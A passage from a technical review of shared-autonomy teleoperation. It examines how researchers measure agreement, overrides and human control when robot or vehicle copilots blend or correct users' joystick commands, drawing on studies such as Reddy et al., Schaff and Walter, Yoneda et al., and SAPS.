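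For some of their grasping trials, Javdani and colleagues also plotted the dot product of the user's input and what the machine added to it. A negative value shows that the machine was pushing against the person at that moment. It doesn't show which of them had more influence on the motion, since the robot hand still moves mostly in the person's direction if their input is stronger. All of these quantities are useful, but a paper that reports "agreement" or "disagreement" needs to state which two vectors it compared.

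### Picking up kitchen utensils

Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, compared the command with the executed action. Ten volunteers moved one hand in front of a camera to make a robot hand take kitchen utensils from a holder and drop them in a bin. A standard controller used a single assistance weight for both position and rotation, and this weight rose towards 1 as the robot neared the goal. So while someone was still adjusting the position, the robot also took over the rotation, which they might not have started on. A second controller gave each dimension its own weight, based on how far the person and the robot had each progressed in that dimension and on an estimate of how willing the person was to accept help there. Each volunteer made nine runs with each controller.

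Bowman and Zhang used two measures of agreement between the user's command and the executed action. The first sums 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two over all the actions in a trial. The second, the "ratio of agreement", is the share of actions for which their dot product is positive. Separate weights gave better agreement on both measures (p < 0.001). People also finished faster with separate weights (p = 0.014), but the difference in success rate was not significant (p = 0.092).

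Neither measure is very good alone. The sum grows with the length of the trial, so the faster controller would have had a lower total even if it agreed no better at any moment. The ratio corrects for length, but it counts every angle below 90° as agreement. In the example above, a machine with three quarters of the authority turned the hand 72° away from the command, and it would still get a perfect score on the ratio. Since the two measures have different faults and separate weights scored better on both, the controller probably did follow people's hands more closely. Bowman and Zhang designed it to do that, so the more interesting result is that people didn't get slower.

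### Tremors and collisions

Sometimes a person is better off when the arm doesn't do what the stick commands. For example, a person may want to move straight ahead at 10 cm per second while a tremor adds 5 cm per second to the command, alternately to the left and right. If the system filters out the tremor, the arm moves straight ahead as the person wants, but the average disagreement angle is 27° because the raw command is always 27° to one side or the other. The angle would be 0° if the arm reproduced the tremor.

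Averaging the command over a short time before comparing it removes most of this. Fu and colleagues average the joystick input over one second before they use it to infer the goal, and the same step would work for measuring agreement. However, a deliberate correction that lasts a quarter of a second mostly disappears too. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) handles a similar problem in goal inference by combining a similarity over the last six commands, for stability, with one for the current command, for a quick response. An evaluation could similarly report both a smoothed and an unsmoothed score. Smoothing does not help with a tremor that always pulls the same way. To correct for that bias, researchers would need to know how the person steers when aiming at an agreed target.

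Collisions are harder to judge because the person meant the command. If someone pushes the hand straight down without seeing how near the table is, the arm might slide sideways along the surface, making the angle between the command and the motion 90°. If the arm stops instead, the executed action has no direction and the angle is undefined, though the distance still records the lost speed. In both cases the assistant overruled the person, who may well be glad it did. Agreement measures can't settle whether it was right to do so. A practical solution is to label safety stops in the recording and score them separately, so that an assistant doesn't appear too controlling just because its users often steered toward obstacles.

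High agreement does not make an action safe. *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, by Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, points out that a linear blend of a wheelchair user's velocity with a path planner's does not guarantee safety. If a post is straight ahead, the user might steer 30° to the left of it and the planner 30° to the right. Both routes are clear, but an equal blend (w = 0.5) drives the wheelchair into the post. The blend differs from the user's command by 30°, while the planner's route differs by 60°, so the crash scores higher on agreement than the planner's safe route.

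### People who push back

People change their commands in response to the assistance, and this can lower the measured agreement even as they get closer to the motion they want. In the earlier example, the machine steers for the mug at 6 cm per second ahead and 8 to the left, with an assistance weight of 0.5. Suppose the person wants something straight ahead. If they push straight ahead at 10 cm per second, the hand goes 27° to the left of where they want. After a few tries they learn to push 53° to the right, at 6 cm per second ahead and 8 to the right. The sideways parts cancel and the hand moves straight ahead at 6 cm per second, but the angle between command and motion has grown from 27° to 53°.

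The arm now moves in the direction the user wanted, although it is slow and the pushing is presumably tiresome. But the disagreement angle has risen from 27° to 53°. It would have dropped to 0° if the user had given up and pushed towards the mug along with the machine. By this measure, users have less control when they get the direction they want than when they give in to the machine.

Real users sometimes adjust their commands to counteract the assistance. Participants told Javdani and colleagues that they had to compensate for the all-goals assistance in their inputs. Bowman and Zhang saw people's hand movements cluster near the pick-up point under the standard controller, and took this as a sign that people were working against the robot there.

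A command given under assistance does not reliably show what the person wanted. Researchers can get around this by comparing the hand's path with one the person chose beforehand, for instance by asking them to trace a line. They can also look at how commands change over the session. If people steer at 0° in the first trials and at 53° in later ones, with the same target, the change measures how much work the assistance is making for them.

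### When the stick and the arm have different dimensions

All the formulas assume that the command and the executed action are the same kind of thing. They differ in the system described by Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, where a person steers a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. A learned decoder turns the two joystick numbers, the "latent actions" of the title, into a movement of the whole arm. The researchers train the decoder on demonstrations so that these two numbers can reproduce the complicated movements people need for cutting or scooping food.

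The decoder also uses the arm's position and the robot's confidence about the goal. Early on, pushing the stick left or right might steer the arm towards a piece of tofu. Once the robot is confident that the person wants the tofu, the same push might tilt the fork for cutting.

The angle between a vector with two components and a vector with seven is undefined. One could compare the executed action with the decoded command instead, because Jeon and colleagues blend the decoded command with the robot's own guidance in the usual way, but this would leave out the part of the machine's assistance that happens during decoding. If someone pushes right to keep travelling and the decoder turns this into a tilt, the arm can execute the decoded command perfectly, for an angle of 0°, while doing something the person never asked for.

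To measure agreement here, researchers need to find out what the person expected. They could show people short clips of the arm moving, ask which way they would push the stick to produce each movement, and compare the answers with what the decoder does. Otherwise, researchers can only measure influence, by testing whether different pushes lead to different outcomes.

### Moments with no input

Many systems keep moving after the user lets go of the joystick, and the formulas give contradictory results when the command is zero. Cosine similarity is undefined because it divides by zero. In most programming languages, the disagreement angle comes out as 0°, which means perfect agreement. Bowman and Zhang's ratio counts the moment as disagreement because the dot product is zero, not positive. The distance between the command and the executed action equals the arm's speed. An evaluation that doesn't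 mention how it handled these moments could have treated them in any of these ways by accident.

Moments without user input are hardly an issue for Collier and colleagues, since their robot arm moves only while the person uses the joystick. They matter a lot for the all-goals assistance in the feeding study, where many people gave little input until the arm had turned the fork and brought it near the food, and only then steered towards the bite they wanted. They may have let go because they approved of what the arm was doing, or because they were waiting to see what it would do. It makes sense to leave these moments out of the agreement score and report separately how much of the time, and how much of the distance, the arm moved without any input.

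A stick that rests slightly off centre still has a direction, so the angle between the user's command and the executed action gives it the same weight as a full push. To correct for this, researchers can treat inputs below a set minimum as zero, or weight each angle by how hard the person was pushing.

### What an average hides

Collier and colleagues average the disagreement angle over each trial, which makes sense for comparing it with a questionnaire answer about the same trial. (Whether the angle tracks how much control people feel is a separate question.) But the average can be badly misleading for judging an assistant. Suppose that in a ten-second reach, the hand is 3° off the command for nine seconds, then 63° off in the last second as the gripper closes on the bottle instead of the mug the user wanted. The mean is 9°, the same as for a harmless assistant that pulls the hand 9° to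 one side the whole way. The median is worse, since it is 3° for the assistant that took the wrong object and 9° for the harmless one.

The pattern is realistic because controllers like Bowman and Zhang's standard one give the machine the largest share of control near the goal, where a small movement determines what the gripper grasps.

Reporting the distribution of angles shows how the two assistants differ. The 95th percentile, the angle that the hand exceeds only 5% of the time, is 63° for the first and 9° for the second. The worst case is also useful, but it is better measured over the worst half-second than from the single worst update, which is often a glitch or a twitch of the stick.

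Neither of these shows when the disagreement happened. To find out, researchers can split each trial into phases, such as approach, alignment and grasp, or count time backwards from the moment the gripper closes. Javdani and colleagues similarly plotted the amount of assistance, measured as the ratio of the machine's contribution to the user's input, against the proportion of the movement completed. In the plot, blending started late, and the ratio for the all-goals assistance fell as people began to steer. A single average for each method would have hidden both patterns.

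For the ten-second reach, a useful entry in a results table would give a median deviation of 3°, a 95th percentile of 63° and a worst half-second of 63°, and would note that the 63° deviation occurred entirely in the last second before the gripper closed. It would also include how far apart the command and the machine's proposal were in that second, and whether the person was touching the stick. Measuring how often such moments occur means counting overrides, which requires a rule for how large a deviation must be to count as one.

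## Learned copilots that are built to stay close to the user's command

Researchers can build command agreement into an assistant's design as well as measure it after a trial. Since 2018, several groups have used quite different methods to train copilots that change the pilot's command only as far as the task seems to require. In tests with people, however, they mostly reported success rates, crashes and questionnaire answers, and left out how close the copilot had stayed to the pilot's command.

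### Picking the closest good action

The copilot that Reddy and colleagues built in 2018 executes the action closest to the command among those it rates as good enough. It rates each action by its value, the total reward it can expect after taking that action, and it measures closeness by the number of components that match the command. The pilot tolerance, α, sets the cut-off. An action is good enough if:

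value − lowest value ≥ (1 − α) × (highest value − lowest value)

Subtracting the lowest value matters when every value is negative, for instance because the vehicle will probably crash whatever it does. Without that step, the cut-off for any tolerance between 0 and 1 would exceed the best action's value, and no action would qualify.

Say the vehicle in Lunar Lander is falling fast and the pilot asks for right thrust with the engine off. The values of the six possible actions in this example are invented:

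| Action | Value | Value above the lowest | Components matching the command | Allowed at α = 0.1 | Allowed at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side thrust, engine on | 60 | 100 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Right, engine on | 40 | 80 | 1 | no | yes |
| Left, engine on | 20 | 60 | 0 | no | yes |
| No side thrust, engine off | −5 | 35 | 1 | no | no |
| Right, engine off (the command) | −10 | 30 | 2 | no | no |
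| Left, engine off | −40 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

At a tolerance of 0.1 the cut-off is 90, so the copilot fires only the main engine and the pilot gets nothing they asked for. At 0.6 the cut-off is 40, and the copilot fires both the main engine and the right thruster, which keeps the half of the command that wasn't dangerous. At 0.7 and above it executes the command unchanged, and the lander keeps falling.

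The cut-off depends on the spread between the best and worst values, even when that spread is small. If the lander is hovering safely and the six values run from 60 to 61, a tolerance of 0.6 still rejects every action below 60.4. The copilot would override a command that is almost as good as the best action, just as it would override one that leads to a crash.

Reddy and colleagues argue that a copilot should stay close to the user's command because people steer by watching the effects of their commands. A player who presses right and sees the lander drift left can't tell whether they pressed too late or the copilot overrode the command. Some pilots also fly nearly well enough unaided and need only small corrections.

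### Simulated pilots, then people

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with three programs that simulated human pilots. The laggy pilot played well but repeated its last action 85% of the time, like someone with slow reactions. The noisy pilot also played well but took a random action 30% of the time, like someone who hits the wrong key. The sensor pilot fired the side thruster towards the landing site and never used the main engine.

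| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The copilot almost never landed at the right site by itself, so the laggy and noisy pilots' commands clearly contributed something.

The sensor pilot, the most interesting of the three for measuring control, did best when Reddy and colleagues set the tolerance to 0, so that the copilot executed only the action it rated highest. To land at all, the copilot has to fire the main engine against this pilot's commands, but it can still learn the pilot's target from them. In another test, the sensor pilot landed at the right site in 46% of episodes with a copilot trained with it, and in at most 10% with copilots trained with a different pilot or with none. So a pilot can determine where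 the lander comes down even though the copilot often overrides its commands.

After 20 practice episodes, each of the 12 participants in the human study flew 30 episodes with the copilot and 30 without. Reddy and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.6, a rough choice based on the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player. The tolerance dropped to 0 when the player pressed no keys. They also added a "do nothing" key, which the copilot treated as a command with the usual tolerance. This neatly separates a player who wants the engines off from one who has no preference, which a recording of ordinary key presses cannot do.

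Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the copilot's help. People using the copilot reached the right site more often than the copilot did alone, but they also crashed more. Participants said the copilot was good at preventing crashes but was somewhat inconsistent and steadied the lander too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

In the drone study, four people had to land a drone on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, and the copilot didn't know which one. They also did better with the copilot's help, but Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants.

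Both studies measured success and crash rates and added informal questions. Reddy and colleagues did not report how often the executed action matched the command. For the drone, the tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot held a key, so the match rate at those times would have been 100% whatever the copilot had learned. How long people held a key would have been more informative.

### The smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe

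The method of Reddy and colleagues works only when the pilot chooses from a list of actions. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, built a copilot for continuous controls. It adds a correction, or "residual", to the command:

executed action = user command + correction

The copilot learns to keep its average correction as small as possible while still earning a required amount of reward. The reward covers what any pilot would want, such as not crashing and staying in bounds, and includes nothing about the goal. A weight sets how much a shortfall in reward counts relative to the size of the corrections. During training, this weight rises automatically while the copilot earns too little reward and falls once it earns enough.

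A copilot that wasn't trained to keep its corrections small could avoid every collision by cancelling the pilot's commands and staying still. Schaff and Walter's copilot is meant to let the pilot make every decision about where to go, even if the pilot changes their mind or picks a goal nobody anticipated.

The size of the correction is the distance between the user's command and the executed action, so this copilot is trained directly on one of the standard measures of agreement. The weakness of this measure is that it is an average, so training can penalize a brief, complete takeover no more heavily than a constant, gentle pull.

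Asking for the smallest correction also doesn't guarantee a small one. In a simulated drone task, Schaff and Walter trained one copilot with a laggy pilot. It reduced that pilot's crashes from 23% to 1%, but also its success from 68% to 6%. With a noisy pilot, success fell from 77% to 1%. They explain that the copilot had a strong stabilising effect, which prevented crashes but also made successes less frequent. In this method, the copilot must first satisfy a required reward, and it minimises its corrections only among the ways of flying that do so. If the reward favours slow, level flight strongly enough, even the smallest acceptable correction can keep the drone from making progress.

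In their human studies, Schaff and Walter compared the copilot with a placebo that left every command unchanged. Participants knew the two only as copilots A and B. With the real copilot, 16 people playing Lunar Lander succeeded in an average of 90% of episodes. Schaff and Walter report success rates of 30% to 80% for Reddy and colleagues' participants, but the two studies used different versions of the game. The same copilot also helped when the task was to fly to a point in the air instead of landing.

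Participants rated the real copilot as more "responsive" (p = 0.00007) and more "consistent" (p = 0.006) than the placebo, even though the placebo followed every command perfectly and did the same thing every time. They may have been judging whether the lander responded the way they hoped, which is hard to achieve without knowing how it handles. Either way, their answers can't replace a measurement of agreement.

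A separate group of 16 people flew the simulated drone. Seven of them succeeded significantly more often with the copilot, and 11 crashed significantly less. They rated it as more helpful and trustworthy than the placebo, but a common complaint was that it often overrode their commands in order to steady the drone, so they ran out of time. The training was meant to minimise such overriding, but we can't tell how justified the complaint was without knowing the size of the corrections.

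### Adding noise to a command and taking it out again

Both of these copilots need a reward function and some kind of pilot to train with. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) needed neither in *To the Noise and Back*. They used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into something resembling its training examples. The examples were the actions of expert pilots flying to many different goals, with the goals removed from the data.

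At each update, the copilot mixes noise into the user's command, and the network then removes it, shifting the result towards what an expert might do in that situation. For example, if the noise schedule keeps 0.8 of the command and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, a thrust command of 0.5 becomes 0.4 plus a random number, usually between −0.6 and 0.6, before the network removes the noise. The executed action stays near the command when little noise is added, but with a lot of noise the command no longer affects the result, and the copilot produces an action typical of an expert flying to some goal, not necessarily the user's.

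The setting is the forward diffusion ratio, which is the number of noise steps applied divided by the number that would erase the command completely. Yoneda and colleagues describe it as a trade between fidelity to the user and conformity to expert behaviour. They also give a bound on how far the executed action can be from the command, taken from work on turning sketches into realistic images. With probability at least 1 − δ:

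distance² ≤ σ² × (Cσ² + d + 2√(−d ln δ) − 2 ln δ)

Here σ is the amount of noise added, d is the number of components in the command and C is an assumed limit on the size of the network's output. The bound grows with the noise, but it is loose. With two thrusters, each taking commands between −1 and 1, no two actions can be more than 2.8 apart. For 95% confidence, the bound is at least 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and over 2.8 at σ = 0.8, where it rules out nothing. Yoneda and colleagues note that the proof is for a different kind of diffusion from theirs, though the intuition is the same. So the bound explains why turning down the ratio keeps the copilot closer to the user, but it is little use for estimating how close any particular copilot stays.

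Their simulated results show what happens when the command disappears. The table gives the share of Lunar Lander episodes that ended at the right site:

| Simulated pilot | Ratio 0 (no help) | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 78% | 79% | 29% |
| Noisy | 21% | 68% | 29% |
| Laggy | 21% | 75% | 26% |
| Gives no input | 0% | 27% | 28% |

At a ratio of 1, it makes no difference who is flying, and the expert lands at the right site about as often as a pilot that does nothing. The expert's crash rate, however, rises only from 12% to 15%. The success rate is a better measure of control here than in experiments where the machine knows the goal, because this copilot needs the pilot's commands to find the right site. But it has to be compared with the success rate of a pilot that gives no input, which reaches the right site 27% of the time at a ratio of 0.4.

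That comparison makes the human results look weaker. Yoneda and colleagues had 17 people play the game. Their success rate rose from 2% without help to 32% with it. If the ratio and the game were the same as in the simulations, the copilot would have succeeded nearly as often with nobody at the controls, and it would have crashed in 19% of episodes instead of 61%. The improvement is real, but most of it might have come from the copilot flying well and sometimes landing at the right site by luck.

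The best ratio also depends on the task. It was about 0.4 in Lunar Lander and 0.2 in a task where a simulated robot arm pushes a block to one of two places. At 0.2, the copilot helped laggy and noisy pilots but reduced an expert's success rate from 99% to 95%.

Fourteen other people used a real robot arm to put a disk on one of two posts. With the copilot, their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and they needed about a third fewer steps. They rated it higher than direct teleoperation on everything except responsiveness. Yoneda and colleagues think responsiveness was the exception because the copilot strongly corrected "unreasonable" commands, such as moving away from both posts, which made people feel it was disrespecting their actions. Someone might back away from the posts for a good reason, such as to get a better view or restart the approach, but if the experts never did that, the copilot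 cannot recognise it as something a person could want.

### What followed partial diffusion

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), in which an intervention function chooses at each moment whether to execute the pilot's action or the copilot's, without blending them. The copilot again learns from expert flights with the goals removed. The paper proves a lower bound on expected reward that depends on how well the pilot and the copilot each perform, whereas Yoneda and colleagues' bound is on deviation. The system executes the pilot's command exactly unless the copilot intervenes, so the main thing to measure is how often it intervenes.

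Later copilots applied similar ideas to faster or more general models. According to *SAPS* (2026), the FlashBack system made this kind of assistance fast enough for real-time use. Another system, Assistron, builds user commands into a ready-made vision-language-action model, a large network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. *SAPS* blends the action proposed by such a model with the operator's command.

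Residual copilots have also moved from simulated vehicles to real robots. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, trained one to help people mesh gears, thread a nut and insert a peg, with clearances of less than a millimetre. The person moves a small copy of the arm to command the position of the hand, and the copilot adds a correction to its position, rotation and grip. (Sha and colleagues multiply the correction by a constant that they also call alpha. Theirs sets the physical size of corrections, which makes it neither an assistance weight nor a pilot tolerance.)

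Sha and colleagues penalise corrections in the training reward instead of minimising them under a requirement. Each update subtracts 0.1 times the size of the correction on a standard scale. Success adds 30, and dropping the object or running out of time subtracts 50. If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, a correction of size 1 would have to last 300 updates to cancel the reward for succeeding. The penalty therefore does little to discourage a brief correction that saves a trial, however large it is.

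They trained the copilot in simulation, where a simulated person gave it commands to correct. The simulated person draws on less than five minutes of recorded commands from real use. It looks up commands recorded in situations like the current one, picks one and plays back a short stretch of the recording with random disturbances added. Because it copies real commands instead of predicting new ones, it is less likely to give an absurd command when the copilot moves the arm somewhere unfamiliar.

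Sixteen students then used the copilot on a real arm. Twelve novices did the gear or peg task, and four experienced operators did the nut task. Success rates rose, by up to 30% for the nut, and people generally finished faster and reported a lower workload and more satisfaction. They also rated how much "correct intent" they felt, and on the gear task novices rated this copilot higher than one trained with a different simulated person. This rating is closer to a measure of control than anything in the earlier copilot studies. But participants knew which trials had assistance. Their instructions also said that they would have "full control" in direct teleoperation and would share control with the copilot, which could easily have influenced their answers.

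Sha and colleagues say that the copilot preserves the person's intent because it only makes corrections, but their instructions to participants suggest that it does more. Once the peg or gear was near the right place, the copilot would complete the insertion, and on the nut it would amplify the person's rotation. If someone turned their hand 40° and the robot turned the nut 60°, the directions would match perfectly even though the copilot had added 20°. The size of the corrections in each phase would show how much of the work participants still did, though they may have welcomed the help.

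### Closeness settings and closeness achieved

Pilot tolerance, required reward, the diffusion ratio and the penalty for a correction all adjust how close the copilot stays to the pilot's commands, but how closely the executed actions match those commands also depends on what the pilot asks for. In the lander example, at a tolerance of 0.6, a pilot who always asks for right thrust with the engine on gets it every time, a match rate of 100%, while one who always asks for right thrust with the engine off never gets it, a match rate of 0%. A pilot who always asks for the action that the copilot rates highest has a match rate of 100% at any tolerance.

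People whose steering the copilot scores poorly therefore lose the most control at any given setting. That may be what they want, since they also need the most help. But if a designer chooses a tolerance by testing skilled volunteers, someone with a tremor will have less control than those volunteers did at the same setting.

Schaff and Walter, like Yoneda and colleagues, say that people want to keep control authority. If so, how much they kept is a result in its own right. The case for reporting it is weaker in the earlier work by Reddy and colleagues, who wanted closeness because it keeps the pilot's commands useful. If closeness is only a means to success, one could argue that measuring success is enough. But their lander study used a single tolerance for everyone, so it can't show whether closeness helped. To find out, they would have had to let people fly with copilots of different tolerances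 and see whether the pilots' commands got worse under the less tolerant ones.

Measuring closeness would take these researchers almost no extra work, because the software for every copilot described here already has both the user's command and the executed action. For a residual copilot, the distance between the two is the size of the correction. Reddy and colleagues could also calculate what their copilot would have done at each recorded moment with a tolerance of 0. If it would nearly always have executed the same action, the closeness rule had little effect, and any agreement arose because the copilot would have chosen the pilot's action without it. Later designs penalise overrides directly or reward the copilot for keeping the user's options open, and they need the same check.

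### What simulated pilots cannot show

Researchers can run thousands of episodes with simulated pilots because, as Reddy and colleagues put it, they "do not run out of patience". Researchers also know each simulated pilot's exact goal and can repeat the test with a different copilot. They can also test unusual pilots, such as the one that gives no input.

Simulated pilots are poor predictors of how well people will do. Schaff and Walter trained their Lunar Lander copilot with programs that imitated nine real players. These programs succeeded in 0.3% of episodes, with or without the copilot, but people succeeded in 90% with it. Yoneda and colleagues' simulated pilots succeeded in 68% and 75% of episodes, compared with 32% for people. Those simulated pilots were experts handicapped by noise or lag, whereas the participants were beginners who had practised for ten episodes.

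A more basic problem is that these programs don't adapt to the copilot. The laggy and noisy pilots choose each command based on the lander's current position and motion. If the copilot ignores them, their next command is as good as if they had steered the lander there themselves. Reddy and colleagues' main reason for closeness is that people steer by seeing what their commands do. That reason doesn't apply to the pilots used in most of their tests, so those tests can't show the harm that closeness is supposed to prevent.

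Sha and colleagues' simulated person has a similar limitation, because its commands come from people working without a copilot. Those commands include no examples of people pushing against a correction, or of people who have learned to make a rough movement and leave the rest to the machine. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that people may act differently once they are assisted, and suggest updating the simulated person as this happens. Schaff and Walter raised the same problem six years earlier.

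A simulated pilot also can't report that the copilot has stopped responding to its commands, or decide not to use it. The drone pilots' comments about overrides and the low responsiveness rating on the disk task came only from human participants.

*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) studied robots that steer instruments through blood vessels, using model vessels. More autonomy did not consistently improve performance or clinicians' acceptance of the system. Clinicians responded differently to a mode where the AI handled translation and one where it handled rotation. Among the AI-driven modes, they gave the best overall ranking to one that took over whole sections of the route, and they particularly liked choosing those sections. Some handed over difficult sections, while others handed over easy ones to save time. They could take back control for critical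 steps or when the copilot was performing badly. Tests with a simulated noisy or laggy pilot could not have shown these preferences, because such a pilot cannot request or decline help.

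## How often the assistant overrides the user, and the user the assistant

Researchers use "intervention" both when a copilot overrides the pilot, for example by firing an engine that the pilot left off, and when a clinician overrides a copilot by taking back an instrument. An intervention rate of 20% can therefore mean that the machine replaced a fifth of the person's commands, or that the person steered for a fifth of the time and the machine did everything else. Here, an assistant override is a moment when the assistant executes something other than the user's command. A user intervention is a moment when the person steps in to correct or replace what the machine is doing.

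The same four numbers describe overrides in either direction. Suppose a reach takes 20 seconds, the software updates ten times a second, and the assistant changes the user's command twice for half a second each and once for three seconds.

- The count is the number of separate overrides, in this case three.
- The rate is the share of updates at which the assistant overrides the command, here 40 of 200, or 20%. For button presses this is simply 1 minus the exact match rate. Some researchers give overrides per minute instead, which would be nine.
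- The duration is how long each override lasts, on average 1.3 seconds here and at most 3.
- The size is how far the executed action is from the command during the override, for instance the distance in centimetres per second.

The number of takeovers and the share of time they fill can move in opposite directions. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drives delivery robots along sidewalks with help from a remote operator. In one test, the researchers replayed recorded trips while a program judged at each update whether an operator would have to take over. With the same driving software and trips, lengthening each takeover from a single 0.2-second update to three seconds cut the frequency from 0.30 to 0.10 takeovers per second, because one long takeover covered several problems, but raised the share of time under operator control from 6% to 28%.

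In a linear blend, an override and an intervention usually happen together, because the executed command matches neither the person's command nor the machine's unless the two are identical.

### Making a copilot pay for its overrides

In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) tried three ways of training copilots to limit how often they override the user. They count an override at any step where the executed action differs from the user's command, however small the difference or its consequences.

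One of the three methods for limiting overrides is a hard budget, which sets a maximum number per episode. The copilot observes how much of the budget is left, so it can learn to save some for later. Once the budget is gone, the system executes every user command unchanged, and during training the copilot loses reward if it still tries to override. This is the only one of the three methods that guarantees a limit, but it limits the count, so a budget of 50 allows an override rate of 5% in an episode of 1,000 steps and 25% in one of 200. The budget did extremely poorly with a laggy simulated pilot, which took much longer to play and therefore needed a larger budget. A copilot that uses up its budget too early also can't stop the pilot from crashing.

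Another method charges a fixed penalty, λ, for every override:

reward = task reward − λ × override

Here "override" is 1 if the executed action differs from the command and 0 if it doesn't. A copilot that learned this perfectly would override only when that improved its expected future reward by more than λ. λ is hard to choose because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards in each game.

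To avoid that choice, Tan and colleagues also let the software tune λ. The designer sets a limit on overrides, and the copilot should do as well as possible within it:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected number of overrides ≤ c

The standard way to solve a problem like this is to turn the limit into a price. To update the price at every step instead of once per episode, they replace c with a permitted rate, c′:

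maximise over copilots, and minimise over λ ≥ 0: expected sum of [reward + λ × (c′ − override)]

After each step, λ changes as follows:

new λ = old λ − step size × (c′ − override)

With a permitted rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, every override raises the penalty λ by 0.009 and every step without one lowers it by 0.001. The penalty stays level when the copilot overrides one command in ten. Tan and colleagues do not discount future rewards in this version, because that would also discount future penalties and so allow more overrides later in an episode.

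They trained ten copilots for each setting and tested each over 100 episodes. The fixed penalty generally did best, reaching a given score with fewer overrides than the other methods, including a copilot that used Reddy and colleagues' tolerance rule. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it achieved a near-optimal return with an override rate of only 0.21.

An override rate such as 0.21 is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the pilot needed overriding. The pilot in the *Mario* test was a program that plays well except for random mistakes. Tan and colleagues' noisy pilot for Lunar Lander acts at random 25% of the time. If the *Mario* pilot did the same, choosing evenly among the game's 12 actions, about 23% of its commands would have been wrong. A copilot that overrides 21% of commands would then be correcting most of the mistakes and little else, which is about the best one could hope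 for. The same rate would be alarming for a pilot who is wrong 2% of the time.

The automatically tuned penalty did worse at keeping overrides low. Tan and colleagues say that users who refuse to give up control more than a tenth of the time can set the permitted rate to 0.1. But they found that the copilot tended to override often whatever the setting, and that the method can't handle users who want very few overrides. Even with a permitted rate of 0, the copilot scored significantly better than the pilot did alone, which is only possible if it was still overriding. They explain that it overrides whenever the benefit is greater than the current penalty. In theory λ would keep rising until the copilot met the limit, so it may not have risen far enough by the end of training. Since the copilot can exceed the permitted rate, an evaluation should report the rate it reached.

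The bigger limitation is that no people took part. Tan and colleagues call the number of overrides "intuitively a reasonable proxy" for the user's experience, since fewer overrides mean that more of the person's actions take effect. This is plausible and fits the complaints of Schaff and Walter's drone pilots about being overridden. But a simulated pilot has no experience to compare the proxy with, so the claim went untested. The proxy could well fail for people who don't mind the assistant overriding a command that would have sent Mario into a pit.

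### What "45% human control" leaves out

*SAPS* reports the opposite kind of rate, the share of time that the person is active. The machine's side is a pretrained vision-language-action policy, and the person steers with a gamepad. Whenever they give no input, the policy has full control. When they do, one of three rules applies:

- Under takeover, the person's command replaces the policy's completely.
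- Under equal blending, each side has half the weight (w = 0.5).
- Under cosine blending, the machine's weight depends on how far the two commands point the same way: w = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 × cosine similarity)).

Fourteen able-bodied people used all three rules and plain teleoperation in simulation, without being told which was active. Thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the rules, show the person's weight, 1 − w, while active and its average over the whole trial.

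| Method on the real arm | Success | Time person active | Person's weight while active | Person's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 8.3% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Equal blending | 64.3% | 45.4% | 50% | 23% |
| Cosine blending | 67.2% | 43.0% | 0.2% to 99.8% | unknown |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 44.3% | 100% | 44% |
| Teleoperation | 34.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People were active for nearly the same share of the time with all three shared methods, at 43 to 45%. But they had about twice as much control with takeover as with equal blending, because while they were active they determined the whole command instead of half of it.

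Cosine blending can leave a person with almost no control even while they are actively steering. If they push 60° away from the policy's direction, at the same speed, the machine's weight is 95% and the arm moves within 3° of the policy's direction. Their input gets most of the weight only if they push roughly backwards. A person who wants to pass an obstacle on the other side might steer for several seconds and barely change the path. *SAPS* acknowledges that blending can run into obstacles when the person and the policy partly disagree like this.

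In simulation, active time ranks equal blending and takeover in the wrong order for human control. People were active 46.5% of the time with blending and 32.2% with takeover, but multiplying by the weight given to their input yields 23% for blending and 32% for takeover. Blending also had a higher workload score (53.1 against 32.2 out of 100) and a lower success rate (44.0% against 65.5%). According to *SAPS*, the likely reason is that one task required people to keep moving directly against the policy, and half the weight wasn't enough. They pushed longer because the arm wasn't doing what they wanted.

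### Control kept, or work left to do?

Tan and colleagues count it as an improvement when an assistant overrides fewer commands, because the person keeps more control, while *SAPS* counts less human activity as an improvement, because it means less work. They are interpreting nearly the same number differently. If a person steers 80% of the time, that can be read as keeping 80% of the control or as being left with 80% of the work.

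*CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines "control percentage" as the rate at which a wheelchair user gives joystick inputs, with a higher value meaning a higher burden. Twenty-one people without impairments drove a powered wheelchair around whiteboards and inflatable dummies in a narrow corridor. In shared mode, the user picked a destination and the chair drove there, but the user could change its course with the joystick on the way. The control percentage was 61.2% in manual mode and 14.0% in shared mode.

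Xu and colleagues measured human control at 61.2% in manual driving, whereas *SAPS* scores teleoperation as 100%. People who have full control still pause, look around and let the device coast. If a study counts all of that time as human control in teleoperation but counts only actual inputs in shared mode, some of the apparent drop in human control comes from the scoring.

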